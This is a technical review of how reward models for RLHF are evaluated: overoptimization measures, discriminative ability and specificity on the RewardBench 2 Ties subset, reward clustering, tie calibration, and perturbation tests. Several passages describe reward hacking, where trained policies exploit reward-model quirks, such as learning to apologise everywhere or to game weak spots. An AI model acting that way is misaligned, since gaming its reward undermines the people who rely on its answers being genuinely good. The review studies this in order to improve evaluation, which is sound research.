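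Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models must be able to tell excellent answers from merely great ones. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 write a grading rubric for each prompt and then refine it by comparing strong answers from other models. On health prompts, a policy trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model, and one trained with rubrics refined on several varied pairs of strong answers won 34.4%. In longer runs, the refined rubrics also delayed the point at which the policy's quality peaked. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but the policy's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

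On pairs of good answers, the refined rubrics were 47.9% accurate, compared with 40.3% for the initial ones. Accuracy can be below 50% because the researchers counted every tie as an error. Their method conflicts with specificity because at each step it takes the two top-scoring answers and adds criteria to separate them. In one medical example, the new criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging, which could well matter to the patient. But if the top two answers were equally good, the method would still add criteria to separate them, and Viswanathan and colleagues would call the result oversensitive.

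### Measuring overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, propose a single number for the degree of overoptimization:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

The variable $x$ is the distance from the original policy ($d$ in the earlier formulas), and $k$ is the largest distance in the experiment. The curve $f$ shows how much true quality improves when an ideal judge picks the best of $N$ answers, and $g$ shows the improvement when the reward model picks. A perfect reward model has $\gamma = 0$, and one that picks at random has $\gamma = 1$ because it brings no improvement. Despite its name, the measure can therefore be high because a reward model is useless, even if true quality never peaks and falls.

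The researchers calculated $\gamma$ for 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. It predicted the results of PPO well, with an $r^2$ (the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains) above 0.7. But it took more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so they looked for a cheaper test that would predict $\gamma$. They compared 16 designs, including these seven:

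| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 human solution | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.032 |
| 1 human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.179 |
| 1 rewritten solution | 1 from Qwen1.5-7B | 0.683 |
| 1 rewritten solution | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.820 |
| 1 rewritten solution | 3 versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.214 |
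| 1 rewritten solution | 3 from various models | 0.915 |
| 3 from various models | 3 from various models | 0.943 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, predicts almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well just by favouring short answers. ArmoRM scored 98.7% on this design, but the answers it picked from sets of 64 were correct for only 37.8% of the problems. A reward model from the Qwen team scored 66.4%, and the answers it picked were correct for 52.8%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend making correct and incorrect answers as similar as possible apart from their correctness.

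They also recommend several comparisons per prompt, with answers from a wide range of models. Three versions of the same answer in different styles add little because they are still too similar.

The researchers suggest using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark, but warn against designing one to match it as closely as possible. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO.

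The measure comes from best-of-N, so it can't detect low reward variance, which Razin and colleagues showed can slow training. The PPO results are also hard to tell apart. For one of the two policies, they ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% of problems solved, compared with 26.2% to 56.2% for best-of-64. With 500 test problems, each figure has a sampling error of about two points.

### The accuracy paradox and a test with human voters

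Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim against accuracy in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Viswanathan and colleagues cite this result as background to their own work.

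The evidence is weak, however. Chen and colleagues graded the policies with three other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best models under test. Grading errors could therefore explain the apparent paradox. Chen and colleagues also used only one dataset, one family of language models and one reward model architecture, as they acknowledge.

Frick and colleagues had people grade the policies instead. They used nine popular reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained one copy on each set with DPO, and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. They then compared the ranking from 12,190 votes with the reward models' results on a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

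Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how well the trained policies performed, with a correlation of about 0.77. It did better than more elaborate measures, such as whether a reward model ranked twenty chatbots in the same order as people did. Reward models' results in their weakest categories were slightly more predictive than their averages, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. However, scores on the first RewardBench, the best-known benchmark of accuracy, correlated negatively with the policies' performance.

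Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained Llama model, though within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. That reward model, or possibly a later version of it, clearly won the competition on disputed pairs that Luo and colleagues ran.

This experiment gives little evidence about overoptimization. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the reward models scored only answers from the starting policy and none from the policy as training changed it. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require something different from a reward model. They also left tied votes out of the accuracy measure, so their results don't show whether specificity matters.

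### The cost of testing policies

Defenders of fixed tests reply that policy tests are impractical for routine use. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine reward models because of the expense. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the results are noisy and may depend on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture, computing power and other settings. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, for example, the results depended heavily on the reward model's lineage.

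A policy test doesn't explain a failure either, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, it can't separate faults in the reward model from faults in the optimization. If a policy barely improves, the reward model may have ranked answers wrongly or scored them too close together, or the developer may have chosen a bad learning rate. Each problem needs a different fix. Measuring discriminative ability and specificity separately at least shows which kind of mistake the reward model makes.

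Human graders may also share the reward model's faults. If a reward model has learned from human preferences to score flattery highly, the people who judge the resulting policy may favor flattering responses too.

### What discriminative ability and specificity would miss

Despite these drawbacks, a policy test can reveal errors that don't show up in either grade. The one overrated answer in a thousand barely changes either grade on random pairs. *CriticHack* (2026) found a comparable problem in a reward model that judges robots from images, which did well overall but poorly on the cases that optimization made more common.

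A policy may also learn to write answers that the test doesn't include. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models that perform similarly on familiar answers can disagree sharply once the policy has moved away from those answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring an answer do better on validation tests than those that don't, but this advantage shrinks in training and often reverses.

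Specificity also doesn't measure whether the score gaps between equally good answers follow a pattern. Suppose two reward models each give clearly different scores to 20% of equally good pairs, so both have a specificity of 0.8. The first model's gaps favour different features on different prompts, while the second's always favour the answer with an apology. A policy trained on the first model's scores learns little from these gaps that carries over from one prompt to the next, but a policy trained on the second's learns to apologise everywhere. Viswanathan and colleagues recognise that a policy can learn from such gaps, but neither of their grades measures how easily it can do so.

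The normal-noise version of their theory doesn't produce overoptimization either. With two quality classes and equally noisy scores, a higher-scoring answer is always more likely to be good, so best-of-$N$ can only improve as $N$ grows.

Developers could close part of this gap by measuring both grades on the highest-scoring answers and repeating the measurement on new answers during training. Repeating it would require new quality labels each time, as well as the training run that a fixed test is meant to avoid.

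## What separate measurement shows about four public reward models

In theory, a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still give equally good ones very different scores. To find out whether real reward models do this, researchers need prompts with several correct answers. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 has 102 such prompts.

### The Ties subset

Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, and checked the answers manually. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

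Each prompt goes through two tests. It passes the accuracy test if the lowest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. It passes the margin test if this lead is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. The final score combines the shares of prompts that pass:

$$\text{Ties score} = 0.6 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{margin}$$

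Ties is one of six equally weighted domains, so the margin test contributes only one-fifteenth of a reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2.

A reward model can get full marks and still score some correct answers much higher than others. Suppose it gives the correct answers "red", "green" and "blue" scores of 9, 7 and 5, and the incorrect answers "brown", "pink" and "black" scores of 0, −3 and −6. The worst correct answer leads the best incorrect one by 5, and the correct answers are at most 4 apart, so the prompt passes both tests. But if a GRPO group contains only the three correct answers, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and training pushes the policy towards "red". The lead over "brown" doesn't prevent this, because "brown" isn't in the group. Viswanathan and colleagues object to the margin test for this reason.

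Even so, the Ties score measures something that the rest of the benchmark does not. Malik and colleagues built reward models from two language models, using the same preference data. The best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.1 on the other five domains and scored 76.4 on Ties, while the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 70.4 and scored 87.6.

Like *Beyond Rubrics*, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the Ties subset because it does not fit a best-of-four test. The paper studies whether reward models are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance of being the best are the best 70% of the time. A calibrated reward model should give two equally good answers the same chance, but without Ties, every prompt in the test has a single best answer.

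### How often equally good answers get different scores

Viswanathan and colleagues used the Ties subset to measure the discriminative ability and specificity of four public reward models. They treated the correct answers to a prompt as one quality class and the incorrect answers as another. They normalized the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 0.10, about a tenth of the spread of the scores on that prompt. In the rainbow example, the scores span 15 points, so the tolerance would be 1.5. Discriminative ability would be 100%, but specificity would be 0% despite the perfect Ties score.

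The results for the unmodified scores were:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

All four reward models nearly always scored a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one. But they also gave clearly different scores to the two answers in 55% to 65% of the pairs that the researchers treated as equally good. The more discriminating models were not more oversensitive, since ArmoRM had both the lowest discriminative ability and the lowest specificity.

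These figures mix pairs of correct answers with pairs of incorrect ones, and both kinds count equally towards specificity. Every prompt has at least three incorrect answers. If a prompt has three correct and nine incorrect answers, 36 of its 39 equal-quality pairs consist of two incorrect answers. But incorrect answers aren't always equally bad. "Turquoise" is a better attempt at naming a rainbow color than "Tuesday", so a reward model should arguably score it higher. The published results don't separate the two kinds of pairs, so we can't tell how often Skywork V1 distinguishes between two correct answers, which is where the charge of oversensitivity is most convincing.

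### Reward clustering

Viswanathan and colleagues try to raise specificity without retraining the reward model. Their method, reward clustering, replaces the scores of a group of answers with whole numbers:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times. Each time, it randomly switches off 2% of the signals inside the network, a technique called dropout, so the four scores differ slightly.
2. The spread of the four scores gives an estimate of the noise in that answer's score.
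3. For each pair of answers, the method calculates the probability that their scores lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other.
4. The method merges the closest answers into groups step by step. It allows a merger only if every pair in the new group has a probability above a cutoff $p^*$.
5. It ranks the groups by average score and gives every answer its group's rank as a reward.

For step 3, the method treats the scores as independent normal variables with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$:

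$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

For example, Skywork V1 scores four correct answers to the Wimbledon prompt at −1.3 (Novak Djokovic), −1.7 (Barbora Strýcová), −8.2 (Hsieh Su-wei) and −15.4 (Juan Sebastián Cabal). For this reward model, $\Delta$ is 10 and $p^*$ is 0.8. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. Djokovic and Strýcová are almost certainly within 10 points of each other, so they merge first. Hsieh's probability of being within 10 points is about 0.99 for each of them and 0.98 for Cabal, so she joins the first group. Cabal can't join them because his probability of being within 10 points of Djokovic is only 0.002. Cabal gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 2. Three of the six pairs of correct answers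 now have equal rewards, but Cabal still gets a lower reward for an equally good answer.

The researchers chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ with the help of 13 handwritten prompts, whose answers they had sorted into quality classes. A fixed $\Delta$ can fit a particular prompt poorly. ArmoRM's $\Delta$ is 0.08, but its scores for all eight Wimbledon answers lie within 0.053 of each other. Unless the estimated noise is large, clustering would give every answer the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt.

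The extra scoring makes training take about 15% longer. In six runs on machines with eight H100 chips, average speed fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

### What clustering changes

On the Ties subset, clustering raised specificity and lowered discriminative ability for every reward model:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4% | 42.4 → 52.5% | 70.8 → 74.9% |
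| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0% | 45.2 → 50.4% | 71.7 → 73.2% |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6% | 41.4 → 78.5% | 69.2 → 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4% | 35.4 → 56.0% | 64.4 → 70.7% |

GRM changed the most, perhaps because its cutoff $p^*$ was 0.6 instead of 0.8, which allows more mergers. Skywork V2's gain of 1.5 points is small compared with the uncertainty, since the two averages have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9 points.

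The gain for Skywork V1 is also in doubt. To see how many dropout passes were necessary, Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the measurement with 3, 4, 8 and 12 passes. With four passes, the default, the repeated measurement gave a discriminative ability of 98.2% and a specificity of 43.6%. The average was 70.9%, almost the same as without clustering. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain why this average differs from the 74.9% in their main results.

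Three simpler methods did worse on the average of the two measures:

| Reward model | Unmodified | Clipping | Averaging | Median threshold | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 70.7% | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7% | 70.7% | 71.1% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| GRM | 69.2% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | 64.4% | 63.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% | 70.7% |

Clipping limits the most extreme 20% of scores, but it leaves most gaps between equally good answers in place. It can even make these gaps larger in the normalized scores, because it narrows the range used for normalization.

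Averaging the scores from four dropout passes improved specificity for none of the four models. It would have helped if the gaps between equally good answers came from random noise that changed from pass to pass, so most of these gaps are probably stable preferences of the reward model. Dropout can't reveal such preferences because they appear in every pass. This suggests that clustering works mainly because $\Delta$ is wide, not because it estimates the noise well. The finding that extra passes make little difference also supports this. A useful further comparison would be to group scores by a fixed distance without dropout, which would also avoid the extra scoring.

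The median threshold gives the upper half of the answers one reward and the lower half another. It scores about the same for every reward model because it always splits the answers in half, however many are correct. Suppose a prompt has three correct and nine incorrect answers, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. The upper half then contains six answers, three of them incorrect. The threshold separates only 18 of the 27 unequal pairs and ties only 21 of the 39 equal ones. That gives a discriminative ability of 67% and a specificity of 54%, close to the measured values of 66–68% and 59–60%.

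### A conflict with the benchmark's own score

By the Ties score, clustering makes all four reward models worse:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Margin | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.0 → 74.5% | 52.0 → 62.8% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 88.2 → 67.7% | 46.1 → 40.2% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 83.3 → 35.3% | 44.1 → 59.8% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 68.6 → 36.3% | 20.6 → 54.9% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

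For Skywork V1, accuracy fell by 24.5 points while discriminative ability fell by only 1.8. The accuracy test is much stricter because a prompt fails if one correct answer ties with one incorrect answer. On a prompt with 27 unequal pairs, a single tie removes less than 4% of the discriminative ability but all of the accuracy.

The accuracy test also penalises a tie as much as a reversal. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar bias in an older measure for machine translation. Under that measure, the metric MaTESe, which often gives translations equal scores, had a correlation of −0.459 with human judgements. Breaking its ties at random raised the correlation to about 0.15, even though random choices can't make a metric better at judging translations.

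But the drop in accuracy is at least partly real. After clustering, GRM rewards at least one incorrect answer as much as or more than a correct one on 65% of the prompts, up from 17%. On many of these prompts, the policy loses some of its incentive to prefer a correct answer. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding errors has reason to take the lower Ties score seriously.

Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the margin rose for three of the four models, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the reported figures conflict with the definition of the margin test. A prompt passes the margin test only if the worst correct answer scores above the best incorrect one, in which case it also passes the accuracy test. The margin figure should therefore never exceed the accuracy figure. Yet clustered GRM has a margin of 59.8% and an accuracy of 35.3%, and ArmoRM also has a higher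 margin than accuracy. With the median threshold, Skywork V1 has a margin of 86.3% and an accuracy of 2.9%.

One likely explanation is that the calculation counts equal gaps as a pass. If all the correct answers and an incorrect one fall in the same group, both gaps in the margin test are zero. Some of the apparent improvement would then come from prompts on which the reward model no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Skywork V2, the only model whose margin fell, doesn't show this anomaly.

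The unmodified Ties scores also differ from those that Malik and colleagues published. Their scores were 74.1 for the first-generation Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 81.2 for its V2 successor, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues scored V1 higher than V2. Each generation includes reward models of several sizes, so the two teams may have tested different ones.

### How much depends on the settings

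The tolerance affects the unmodified scores far more than the clustered ones. If clustering sorts the answers to a prompt into at most ten groups and the normalization divides by the range of the rewards, neighbouring groups are at least one-ninth, or 0.11, apart, which is more than the tolerance of 0.10. Lowering the tolerance to zero would then leave the clustered results unchanged, while the specificity of the unmodified scores would fall almost to zero. Raising the tolerance would improve the specificity of the unmodified scores and make clustering look less useful.

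Viswanathan and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.10 because it gave the strongest results for the unmodified scores in most settings. This is a fair way to choose, but the value is hard to reconcile with their theory, which predicts that the best tolerance is more than half the distance between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers.

We can use the normal-noise model to estimate how much a wider tolerance might help. For Skywork V1, a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4% imply a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.2 and a tolerance of 0.19 times the distance between the class averages. Under the model, the best tolerance is 0.58 times that distance, or about 0.31 on the normalized scale. Discriminative ability would be 89% and specificity 91%, for an average of 90%. By the same calculation, the averages would be 87% for Skywork V2, 84% for GRM and 78% for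 ArmoRM. All four are higher than the averages after clustering.

These predictions are rough because they are based on only two numbers per reward model and on the assumption that the noise is normal and equally large on every prompt. If the researchers did try wide tolerances and found 0.10 better, real scores must differ greatly from what this model of the noise implies. Publishing both measures over a range of tolerances would show whether the predictions hold.

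If normalization divides scores by their range, one incorrect answer with a very low score can make a reward model look less oversensitive. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 0 to 10, and two correct answers score 10 and 8.5. The tolerance is a tenth of the range, or 1 point, so the two answers don't tie. If one of the incorrect answers scored −10 instead of 0, the tolerance would be 2 points and the two correct answers would tie, although their scores hadn't changed.

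The verdict on clustering also depends on weighting the two measures equally. Clustering adds 5.6 points of specificity for each point of discriminative ability lost for Skywork V1, but only about 2.5 for the other three models. A developer who considers a missed difference three times as harmful as a spurious one would therefore cluster Skywork V1's scores but not the other models' scores.

Another way to judge the trade is by the share of ties that are correct, which Deutsch and colleagues call the precision of ties. On a test with as many equal pairs as unequal ones, at least 93% of GRM's ties would join equally good answers before clustering, and at least 82% would after clustering, which creates many more ties.

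### Choosing the tolerance from the data

Tie calibration, which Deutsch and colleagues devised for translation metrics, finds the best tolerance for each metric. On the English-German data, the best tolerance was 0.04 for Metric-X, whose scores are continuous, 15 for a metric that uses GPT-3.5 to rate translations, and zero for MaTESe, which already produces many ties.

Deutsch and colleagues select the tolerance on the same data they use to rank the metrics. They argue that this is fair because every metric gets the same advantage. But Viswanathan and colleagues tuned clustering on prompts outside the Ties subset, so a comparison of clustered and unmodified scores would need separate prompts for choosing the tolerance.

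The result of tie calibration also depends on what it maximizes. For ArmoRM's scores on the eight Wimbledon answers, no tolerance classifies more than 16 of the 28 pairs correctly. A tolerance of 0.053 reaches this maximum by tying every pair, so the procedure could treat ArmoRM as a reward model that gives every answer the same score.

Maximizing the average of discriminative ability and specificity instead gives a tolerance of 0.042. At that tolerance, discriminative ability is 25% and specificity is 81%, for an average of 53%. A constant reward model would average 50%, so ArmoRM is barely better than no reward model on this prompt. Deutsch and colleagues allow for maximizing other statistics and suggest choosing the one that best matches how people will use the metric.

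They also found that most of the new ties for Metric-X were between high-scoring translations, which people had often rated as error-free. They therefore suggest first finding a threshold for perfect translations and then calibrating a tolerance for the rest. The same approach could suit reward models on prompts where many answers are fully correct.

However, tie calibration changes only the evaluation. A policy trained on the unmodified scores is still affected by every difference between them, including those the evaluation counts as ties. Removing these differences from training requires changing the rewards themselves, as clustering does.

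## Can two answers be equally good, and how would one test for it?

The specificity figures for the four public reward models rest on the assumption that all the correct answers to a prompt are equally good. If they aren't, some of the apparent oversensitivity may reflect real differences in quality. And if no two answers are equally good, specificity measures nothing.

### The argument for quality classes

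Viswanathan and colleagues argue that most prompts have many equally useful answers. If someone asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, "Simona Halep", who won the women's singles, is as useful an answer as "Robert Farah", who won the men's doubles. They also argue that people have a limited ability to perceive differences between answers, so quality has a finite number of levels, which their theory represents with whole numbers.

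The argument that several answers can be equally good is convincing for questions that ask for any one item from a list. Even the Wimbledon prompt is open to some doubt, because many people who ask it probably mean the singles champions and would find "Robert Farah" an odd reply. Most requests to a chatbot are also much more open-ended.

Limited perception can explain why readers cannot tell some pairs of answers apart, but it does not sort answers into classes of equal quality. An explanation could have a hundred versions, each very slightly vaguer than the one before, so that no reader can tell neighbouring versions apart but everyone can tell the first from the last. If indistinguishable versions always belonged to the same quality class, all hundred would be in one class, and the first would count as no better than the last. Indistinguishable pairs are enough for measuring specificity.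 But a method that sorts answers into groups, such as a threshold or reward clustering, must either put all hundred versions in one group or separate two neighbours that no reader can distinguish.

### The argument for finer grades

People often report small differences between answers when asked, which is a reason to doubt that ties are common. In some preference datasets, annotators mark one answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such labels, and the models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time on new data. This is a lenient test, but the result suggests that the finer grades are not arbitrary.

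A preference can also be real but too weak for any one person to be sure of it. If 52% of a chatbot's 100 million users would choose answer A over answer B, 4 million more people prefer A than prefer B. A reward model trained on enough comparisons might detect this difference, and a developer who forced the two scores to be equal would discard it.

This argument supports only a small score gap between A and B. It also has little force for pairs that differ only in a trivial way, such as the order of two items in a list. Telling the two kinds of pairs apart is difficult because their votes can look the same.

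### Three reasons for an even vote

An even split between two answers can have at least three causes:

- **True equality.** A user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark" and the other is "Shark and dolphin". Nobody has a reason to prefer either, so a reward model should give them the same score.
- **Divided opinion.** One letter of condolence promises to pray for the family, and another leaves this out. Religious readers may strongly prefer the first letter and others the second. The average preference may be zero, but almost everyone cares which letter they get.
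- **A difference too small to detect.** Two explanations of photosynthesis differ in one sentence, which is slightly clearer in the first. In a very large vote, 52% would choose the first, but a small vote can't show this.

If $n$ independent votes split evenly between two answers, the margin of error is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Ten votes give a margin of 31 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 votes. Finding no preference among ten raters is therefore very weak evidence that the answers are equally good.

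Divided opinion is easier to recognise, because researchers can ask the same people again. Readers with a firm view will nearly always repeat their choice. If the answers are truly equal, and the researcher shuffles their order and requires a choice, readers will pick the same answer again only about half the time. But asking again doesn't distinguish true equality from a tiny difference. If each vote independently has a 52% chance of going to the better answer, two votes by one person agree 50.08% of the time.

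Most preference data contain too little information for either test. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a substantial fraction of comparisons in four recent datasets have split votes, which standard methods reduce to the majority's choice. Some developers train on the share of votes instead, but the Bradley-Terry model can then represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. A 60% vote for one answer gives a score gap of 0.41, whether everyone leans slightly towards that answer or 60% of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the other.

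### When one rater can defend both verdicts

Viswanathan and colleagues expect preferences between equally useful answers to be even on average, and attribute any imbalance to "rating indeterminacy". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use this term when a single rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating, which differs from disagreement between raters. For example, one person may think a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or harmless, because the instructions don't define toxicity or the context is missing.

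A forced choice conceals this. Suppose a share $a$ of raters think only "A is better" is defensible, a share $b$ think the same of "B is better", and the remaining share $c$ could defend either verdict. If a fraction $f$ of these undecided raters pick A when they have to choose, the vote for A is

$$P(A) = a + f\,c$$

A vote of 50% fits $a = b = 0.5$, where half the raters firmly prefer each answer. It also fits $c = 1$ and $f = 0.5$, where every rater is undecided and picks at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can't infer the underlying judgements from forced choices unless raters have an option for every combination of verdicts. For comparisons, they recommend adding a clearly defined "Tie" option. Where this isn't possible, they suggest letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

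To see how much the format matters, the researchers compared eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could give a judge up to 30% worse than choosing by agreement with sets of reasonable ratings. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked best by agreement with the sets but seventh of eight by agreement with forced-choice ratings. However, the researchers had no such sets from human raters, so they simulated them using rates of indeterminacy in the range that the language models had shown. The experiment shows that indeterminacy could badly distort an evaluation, but it doesn't measure how common indeterminacy is among people.

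Indeterminacy also differs from equality. A rater might say that A is better for someone in a hurry and B is better for someone who wants detail, and can defend both verdicts without thinking the answers equally good for anyone. Indeterminacy therefore only partly supports the idea of quality classes, but it does explain why a majority vote for one answer doesn't prove that the answer is better.

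### Building pairs that ought to be equal

Collecting many votes is expensive, so researchers usually construct pairs whose quality should be equal, or at least whose ranking should not change, though none of the methods for doing this is entirely reliable.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 uses prompts that have several correct answers. People can check whether the answers are correct, but correct answers can still differ in quality, and results on short factual prompts are weak evidence of how a reward model scores essays or advice.

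Viswanathan and colleagues also built longer pairs, using prompts whose instructions a program can check. A language model wrote answers in confident language and in hedged language, with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers treated a confident and a hedged answer as equally good if both passed the check or both failed it. That assumption is disputable, because *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hedging should never raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of an incorrect one. By that standard, a reward model can legitimately score the two versions differently, favoring the confident one when the answer is correct and the hedged one when it is incorrect.

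*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed prompts and answers from the first RewardBench in 28 ways that keep their meaning, then measured how often ten leading reward models still ranked the better answer higher. Some changes were paraphrases or translations into Spanish and back. Others added quotation marks, extra spaces or typing errors, renamed the variables in a program, or swapped the formats of two mathematical answers. In one case, changing only the format of the mathematical answers reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven models that output scores directly, the most accurate one lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

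These tests measure ranking, not specificity. Wu and colleagues chose rankings because exact equality is hard to guarantee. For example, an answer wrapped in quotation marks means the same thing but arguably looks worse. If both answers in a pair are wrapped in the same quotation marks, their order should not change. But a reward model can pass this test even if both scores change a lot. The researchers report that some edits had little effect on accuracy but drastically altered the scores, which may be a sign of oversensitivity.

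Even a large shift in score isn't proof of poor specificity, because many of the changes affect the prompt as well as the answer. Rewording the prompt can shift every answer's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect training. A test of specificity should keep the prompt fixed and rewrite only the answer.

Wu and colleagues did this when they trained a more robust reward model. They had a language model paraphrase each answer $y$ as $\tilde y$ and minimised

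$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the answer's rating in the training data and $\alpha$ was usually 10. The second term penalises any score gap between an answer and its paraphrase, so it trains for something very close to specificity. The table shows ranking accuracy on the original pairs and on the changed ones:

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Training with the penalty |
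|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3% | 90.5 → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6 → 54.1% | 66.4 → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3% | 78.9 → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9% | 84.9 → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced accuracy on the original pairs in every category, but raised accuracy on the changed pairs in all except safety. It also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases. When the two reward models picked the best of 64 answers, or picked answers for fine-tuning a language model, a language model judge preferred the results from the one trained with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons. The main weakness is that another language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them only on a small scale. If a paraphrase is clumsier than the original, the penalty trains the reward model to ignore a real difference.

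RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, varies the style of an answer while keeping its substance, to test whether length or formatting changes a reward model's score. However, style variants are less certain to be equally good than close paraphrases are. Headings and bullet points may help a reader find a step in a recipe, but they would look out of place in a condolence letter. A longer version may also add useful detail.

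**Perturbation tests.** Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, used RM-Bench's data to test 26 reward models under ten changes, five to the prompt and five to the answers. For each pair, they converted the score gap between the better and the worse answer into the Bradley-Terry probability that the better one wins. They call this probability the model's confidence, and they compared it before and after each change:

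$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{mean drop in confidence}}{\text{standard deviation of the drops}}$$

A statistical test then estimated whether a drop this large could be due to chance. It randomly swaps the "before" and "after" labels within pairs many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme. The table lists results for five of the changes on the chat prompts:

| Change | Reward models with a significant drop |
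|---|---|
| Translating the answers into another language | 22 of 26 |
| Replacing key words with synonyms | 20 of 26 |
| Adding Markdown structure to the answers | 9 of 26 |
| Lengthening the answers | 4 of 26 |
| Adding quotation marks and similar emphasis to the prompt | 2 of 26 |

This method can detect a loss of confidence too small to reverse a ranking. Confidence dropped significantly under six of the ten changes for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking. It did not drop significantly under any of them for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which won Luo and colleagues' competition on disputed pairs.

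But some of the drops may be justified. If a user asks a question in English and both answers are in another language, both may be nearly useless, which would shrink the quality gap between them. The test also penalizes only drops. Adding Markdown raised the Skywork V2 model's confidence by about half a standard deviation, which didn't count against it, although the substance of the answers was supposed to be the same. Because every pair has a better and a worse answer, the results measure how stable a reward model's discrimination is, not whether it scores equal answers equally.

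Zang and colleagues also used each of ten reward models to train two policies, one on ordinary prompts and one with the changes added. The larger a reward model's drops, the worse the policy trained with the changes did against the one trained without them, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They had picked five reward models with small drops and five with large ones, and leaving out the middle of the range tends to inflate a correlation.

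### What the extra differences track

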